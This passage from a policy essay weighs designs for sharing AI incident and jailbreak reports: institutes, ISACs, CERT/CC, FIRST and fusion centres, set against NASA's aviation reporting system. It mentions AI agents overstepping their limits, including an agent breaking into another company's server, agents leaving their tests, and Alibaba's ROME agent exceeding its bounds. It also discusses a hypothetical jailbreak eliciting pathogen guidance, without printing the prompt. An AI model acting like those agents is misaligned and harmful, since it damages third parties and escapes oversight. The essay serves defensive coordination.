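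An institute would also have to staff a telephone desk at all hours, which takes about five people because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* budgets $400,000 for each specialist, so one desk would cost about $2 million a year. AISI could probably cover that from its budget of about $80 million, but it would take a fifth of CAISI's budget.

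The institutes' staff know how agents misbehave and how to read the records afterwards, as AISI showed when it handled its own incident in July. But a national CSIRT also copies disks, looks for stolen passwords and helps rebuild servers in organisations it has never visited. Testing models gives staff little practice at those tasks.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, points out that the first institutes can't impose sanctions or make a company pause a deployment. This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because CERT/CC can't force anyone to write a patch either. The bigger problem is that no one has arranged to notify the institutes of incidents. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare intrusion nine days after OpenAI's email, and the power to fine OpenAI would not have shortened that delay.

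An institute would therefore make a poor national response team, but it could be a good specialist for such a team to consult. The national team would take the freight company's call and help the company lock the intruder out. If the logs showed signs of an AI agent, the team would ring a named person at the institute, who could say which developers' agents behave like that and how to reach those developers' security staff. The two organisations would need to agree on this beforehand and practise it.

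An institute could, however, reasonably be the first contact for dangerous capabilities that haven't yet harmed anyone, and most such cases could wait until morning. If Alder found that its new model could help someone grow a pathogen, few response teams would have anyone on staff who could judge the finding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* assigns one such problem, models that act autonomously, to a team inside the coordinator because it doesn't fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

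### As the hub of a sharing centre

An institute acting as a hub would do for AI developers what FS-ISAC's analysts do for banks. This role makes the best use of what institutes have.

An analyst at FS-ISAC can check a suspicious domain in public records, but checking a jailbreak means running it many times on several companies' models. A rival developer that tried this through ordinary accounts might soon have them blocked. The British and American institutes already test several developers' models by agreement, and *Signals in the Noise* says AISI has had more access before release than any other independent body. An institute could test Birch's model for a weakness that Alder had reported, so that Alder would not have to, and tell Birch the result without revealing the source. The agreements would have to permit this, because a developer may have given access to its model for a narrower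 purpose.

An institute also has no product to sell, so it could warn a small developer without helping a competitor, which the Frontier Model Forum's members could not do. It might also notice a pattern that no single company could see, such as agents leaving their tests at several companies in the spring of 2026.

The most obvious objection is that CAISI could not take on this work without new funding. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that a coordinator handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year would need 15 staff and about $8 million, which is four fifths of CAISI's budget.

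CAISI has also had a new name, new priorities and a rapid change of directors in less than two years. A developer deciding what to admit today can't be sure who will read its report next year. AISI has been steadier, but government policy created it too, and a later government could change its remit.

Developers may also fear what other parts of the government will do with their reports. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to take down its model Mythos 5 and the safeguarded version, Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision and said that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. Officials may have had good reasons, but a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that reporting it to a federal office could lead to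 a similar shutdown and loss of revenue.

NIST's lack of regulatory power doesn't fully remove this worry. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. CAISI also works with the NSA and has reportedly begun reporting informally to the White House. These connections give CAISI access to classified knowledge about threats, but a rule like the one that separates E-ISAC from NERC's enforcement staff would have to cover all these connections. Such a separation would be even harder for the EU AI Office, because it supervises the developers itself.

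Contracts could deal with some of this. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests adapting the agreements DHS uses for regular exchanges. Under these agreements, an agency promises to use information only for stated purposes and to keep it from the sender's competitors. Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, since defenders rarely need these details and a thief would want them. But a contract with an agency wouldn't stop a shareholder or a victim from suing the developer.

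The institute would also need to keep the staff who handle shared information separate from its testers. AISI publishes test results that name models. If Alder reported a slow monitor to AISI, and AISI later published poor test results for Alder's monitors, Alder would suspect a connection even if there was none.

### NASA and the pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, crashed into a mountain after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a briefing by the director of the system of that name, which NASA now runs, says the United pilots told their company. NASA (2016) says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also heard about the near miss. But nobody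 had a way to pass the warning to TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in April 1975, and it failed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces much of the failure to distrust of the FAA. Pilots' and owners' groups believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions, and few people wanted to confess to the agency that could punish them. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, a science agency with no power over pilots, to act as an "honest broker".

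The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, and NASA runs it. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and strays into restricted airspace. She sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Two experts screen it within three days for anything urgent, and an analyst may call her for details. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, removes anything else that might identify her, and adds the account to a public database. If the same instruction could mislead other pilots, NASA sends an alert to whoever can change it.

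The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In the system's early years, NASA forwarded reports of these, with the names attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

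Pilots and other aviation workers have used the system heavily. NASA had received more than 1.3 million reports by July 2016, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* records growth from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year. One early alert led an airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain. Report counts don't measure how many accidents the system has prevented, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics drawn from voluntary reports.

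The history is good evidence that a government science agency can hold confidential reports for decades, even when a regulator pays for the work. It doesn't show how much NASA's independence contributed, because the aviation organisations also won some changes before they agreed to recommend the system to their members, and Eisenbraun credits the immunity as well. When the head of the FAA announced in 1979 that he planned to abolish the immunity, the reaction was so hostile that he had to compromise. An AI institute should expect a similar attempt after the first serious incident that a developer has reported in confidence.

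Two American proposals would copy this arrangement for AI. The Federation of American Scientists has published a plan for a national reporting hub, likely run by NIST, that would cover dangerous capabilities as well as confirmed harms. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a form that requires minimal information and lets reporters add as much as they want. Contributors could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. ARI notes that existing AI incident databases, which can't offer legal guarantees, mostly collect cases that the media have already covered.

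The SAFE proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance also cites NASA's system but gives no organization NASA's role. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, notes that the draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". An institute could take on that role by running the confidential part of an exchange while industry kept the other functions.

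The comparison with aviation fails in several ways, though. A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among many thousands of others. The early system also left the airline and the make of aircraft out of its database at the request of aviation groups. Anonymity is much harder to provide for the five to ten companies that would send most of the reports about advanced AI.

Immunity is also harder to arrange. The FAA could promise not to penalise pilots because it was the agency that would have penalised them. An AI developer may face legal action from several US states, the EU, foreign prosecutors and the owner of the hacked server, and no single agency can promise immunity from all of them. In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the incidents of 2026. He also points out that air traffic controllers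 can see an aircraft stray without being told. Pilots have a reason to file a report because the FAA may find out anyway, whereas AI developers can often expect an incident to go unnoticed.

NASA's exclusions would matter too. Birch's leak, which no agent had used, resembles the near misses that NASA handles. But Alder's agent broke into another company's computer, and under rules like NASA's the report might go straight to a prosecutor. Such a system would also be too slow for some attacks. NASA screens reports within three days, which is fast enough to correct a confusing instruction to pilots, but the attack on Hugging Face was over within that time.

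### The network as a FIRST for AI

FIRST began as a way for response teams to find and trust one another across borders. Members of the international network of AI safety institutes already meet and test models together. The network could play a similar role without the power to command anyone, which FIRST also lacks.

But the network has only ten members, all of them governments or parts of governments. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out that Kenya is the only African one. A developer that trusts one institute might also not want sensitive data about its model to circulate in several jurisdictions, as Araujo and colleagues noted. The EU's member is a regulator, so a report to AISI that reached the whole network would also reach an office that can fine the developer.

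The network could still do the easiest parts of FIRST's job fairly soon. Each member would name someone to answer urgent calls, and all would adopt the Traffic Light Protocol and rehearse an incident once or twice a year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak areas, and exercises would also reveal out-of-date contact details. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the institutes will need secure systems for exchanging data. Those would take longer to set up, but the institutes could send a short warning without them, like the one AISI could have sent in July.

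Institutes could also take part in FIRST itself. Full membership might be difficult, because a team has to define its constituency and its responsibility to that constituency. An institute could instead ask for one of its staff to become a liaison. That person would meet people from response teams in many more countries than the network covers.

### Other designs

Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated organisation, such as an AI-ISAC, with its own staff, reporting system and contacts in government. Their high ranking for information sharing combines three separate ideas. Governments sharing threat intelligence with AI companies ranked second in importance, and recommending how companies should share incident reports ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. The third, an "ISAC for AI", ranked seventh in importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.08, compared with 0.59 for the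 reporting recommendations. The experts apparently thought a new organisation would be valuable but take a lot of effort, or that enough people were already working on one.

These rankings depend on very few people. Fourteen experts took part in the workshop that scored importance, and seven others estimated effort. The top mark counted for 100 points and the next one for 10. The ISAC's average of 37.9 implies that nine people scored it and three of them gave it the top mark. If one of those three had given it the next mark down, the average would have been 27.9 and the ISAC would have dropped out of the top ten.

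Some of the twelve contributors also declared conflicts of interest. Three work for Irregular, which tests security for AI developers and governments and helped to design the study. Another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. The disclosure lists the recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as security audits. The list doesn't include a sharing centre, so the small sample is probably the bigger weakness here.

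A dedicated centre for a small industry is feasible. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that eight competing telecom companies founded their own centre, with their security chiefs as its board and a former CISA and FBI official as its director. Frontier AI has about as many large companies. They could easily pay for an AI-ISAC, and it wouldn't depend on who won the next election. However, it would have to compete with its own members to hire people who can assess jailbreaks.

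Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts from several organisations would combine what they know. For example, a developer can see that someone keeps asking its model about a particular toxin, and an intelligence agency may know that the same person works for a foreign weapons programme. Neither can judge the danger alone, and the agency's information is usually classified. Hersman argues that combining such information matters most for biology, where companies and government have no established way to share it. The experts' second-ranked idea, that governments share intelligence with AI companies, supports her proposal more than it supports an ISAC.

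A fusion centre would need people with security clearances and would serve a few large American developers. That arrangement makes sense for intelligence about weapons, but it would be a poor way to tell hundreds of small companies about a leaking package server. It would also depend on developers confiding in officials soon after the dispute over Mythos 5, which Hersman herself says has left trust low.

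The least ambitious design leaves reports with the organisations that already receive them and uses institutes as technical advisers. Carnegie Mellon University already has a team for AI security incidents alongside CERT/CC, and it can draw on decades of experience in coordinating disclosure. IT-ISAC also argues for using existing channels. CERT/CC or a national team would take the report, ask an institute to test it, and then contact those who need to know. This would avoid the need to build a new set of contacts, but the agencies would have to work together closely. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA is missing from the task force now considering these questions, and that experts think its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes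 a recommendation that would give CISA a firmer role as the lead agency for the AI industry.

All these designs rely mainly on developers' willingness to share information. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead require a developer to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to change its procedures, so Birch couldn't ignore the warning. But developers would voluntarily report few near misses to an agency with those powers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in other industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Aviation has both, with separate organisations for investigating accidents and collecting reports of near misses.

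### One jailbreak, six ways to pass it on

Suppose that on Monday morning Alder's testers find a prompt that, in about one of every ten attempts, gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Alder doesn't know it yet, but the same prompt works on models from two American companies, Birch and Cedar, and a French one, Dogwood. The times below are invented, on the assumption that Alder reports the prompt at once and everyone who receives the report does their job.

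| Design | Who tests the other models | Who learns, and when | Who may hear nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute as response team | The institute, on Monday afternoon | Birch and Cedar on Monday evening | Dogwood, which is outside the constituency |
| US institute as hub | The institute, on Monday afternoon | Birch and Cedar on Monday evening, without Alder's name; small members get a safer test on Tuesday | Dogwood, unless the hub admits foreign members |
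| Network as FIRST | The US and French institutes, each for its own developers | Birch and Cedar on Monday evening, Dogwood on Tuesday | Developers in countries outside the network |
| AI-ISAC | Every member tests its own model | All members on Monday, including Dogwood if it has joined | Developers that haven't joined |
| Fusion centre | Government specialists and cleared company staff | Birch and Cedar on Monday evening, with any intelligence about who wants such help | Dogwood, and everyone without a clearance |
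| CERT/CC, advised by an institute | The institute, at CERT/CC's request | Birch, Cedar and Dogwood by Thursday; the public some weeks later | Anyone outside the case until publication |

An institute with access to the models has a clear advantage here because its software can run the prompt often enough on each one in an afternoon. The institute can then send the prompt only to the companies that need it. An AI-ISAC that sent the working prompt to all its members would run a greater risk of a leak, though it could send them a safer version first. The institute can also test each company's fix on Friday, when the companies might otherwise have to rely on one another's claims that the fixes work.

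The AI-ISAC and CERT/CC are better at reaching Dogwood because both can work across national borders. CERT/CC is slower, since it promises only to respond within three days, but it is the only one of the six that normally ends by informing the public. It would have to publish a description of this prompt that didn't contain the attack.

The difference between Monday evening and Thursday is small compared with the time Alder might spend deciding whether to report at all. Its lawyers would remember what happened to Mythos 5. They might be comfortable reporting to an AI-ISAC, or to the Frontier Model Forum if all four companies belonged to it, but much less comfortable reporting to a fusion centre. The 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect Alder under any of these designs.

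An institute can sometimes avoid this problem by finding the jailbreak itself. If AISI's testers discover the prompt while working on Birch's model, they don't need any company to report it. They can check the other models they have access to and alert the companies, if the testing agreements allow it. This requires neither a new organisation nor a safe harbour for Alder, but it would catch only what institutes test for.

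### Developers outside the network

None of these designs would reliably reach a developer in China, which isn't a member of the network. FIRST covers far more countries, but its suspensions of Huawei and of Russian and Belarusian teams showed that it has to follow American law and is affected by its members' politics.

There are selfish reasons to warn Chinese developers. The weakest-link argument for helping small developers applies to them too, since people anywhere can download some of the leading Chinese models. Chinese developers could also send useful warnings back. Flores's comment on the CircleID article describes an incident in which ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, exceeded its bounds. A cloud firewall detected the activity, and the team first took it for an ordinary security incident. They found that their own agent was responsible only when they compared the firewall's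 timestamps with the training records. This account might have been useful to OpenAI's responders in June. Alibaba's researchers included it in a longer technical paper that, according to Flores, the press overlooked for months.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls shared incident reporting an area of mutual interest for countries and companies, and compares it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. The comparison holds for only some information. A report of an attempt to steal model weights might implicate the government receiving it. Test results on what an unreleased model can do would also be useful to a rival, and Thurnherr would keep them even from the network. But a rival state gains little from hearing that a type of prompt defeats safeguards on many models, since its own researchers could probably find such prompts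 themselves.

Alder's prompt could therefore reach a Chinese developer in stages. CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, so they could probably find out whether the prompt worked on it. One of them, or CERT/CC, would write to the developer's security team as it would to any manufacturer. It would describe the weakness and offer a test that didn't contain the full prompt. If nobody answered, the sender could contact China's national response team. Once the other developers had fixed their models, a public notice would reach everyone else. The sender's lawyers would have to check export and sanctions rules first, preferably before there was anything urgent to send.

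Writing the messages beforehand would also help. Chatham House argues for ready-made protocols, such as one for reporting threats from AI-enabled biological weapons design, so that governments don't have to wait for a treaty or improvise in a crisis. Such a protocol might specify which office in each country accepts warnings, in which languages, and what the recipient promises not to do with them. It wouldn't make rival governments trust each other, but they could keep an accurate list of contacts without that trust.

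Other countries, including most in Africa, lack a channel because they are not members of the network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute for the whole continent that would test locally developed models, but creating it will take years. FIRST already has members in 115 countries, so for now a warning will reach more countries if an ordinary response team can understand and act on it without an AI specialist.
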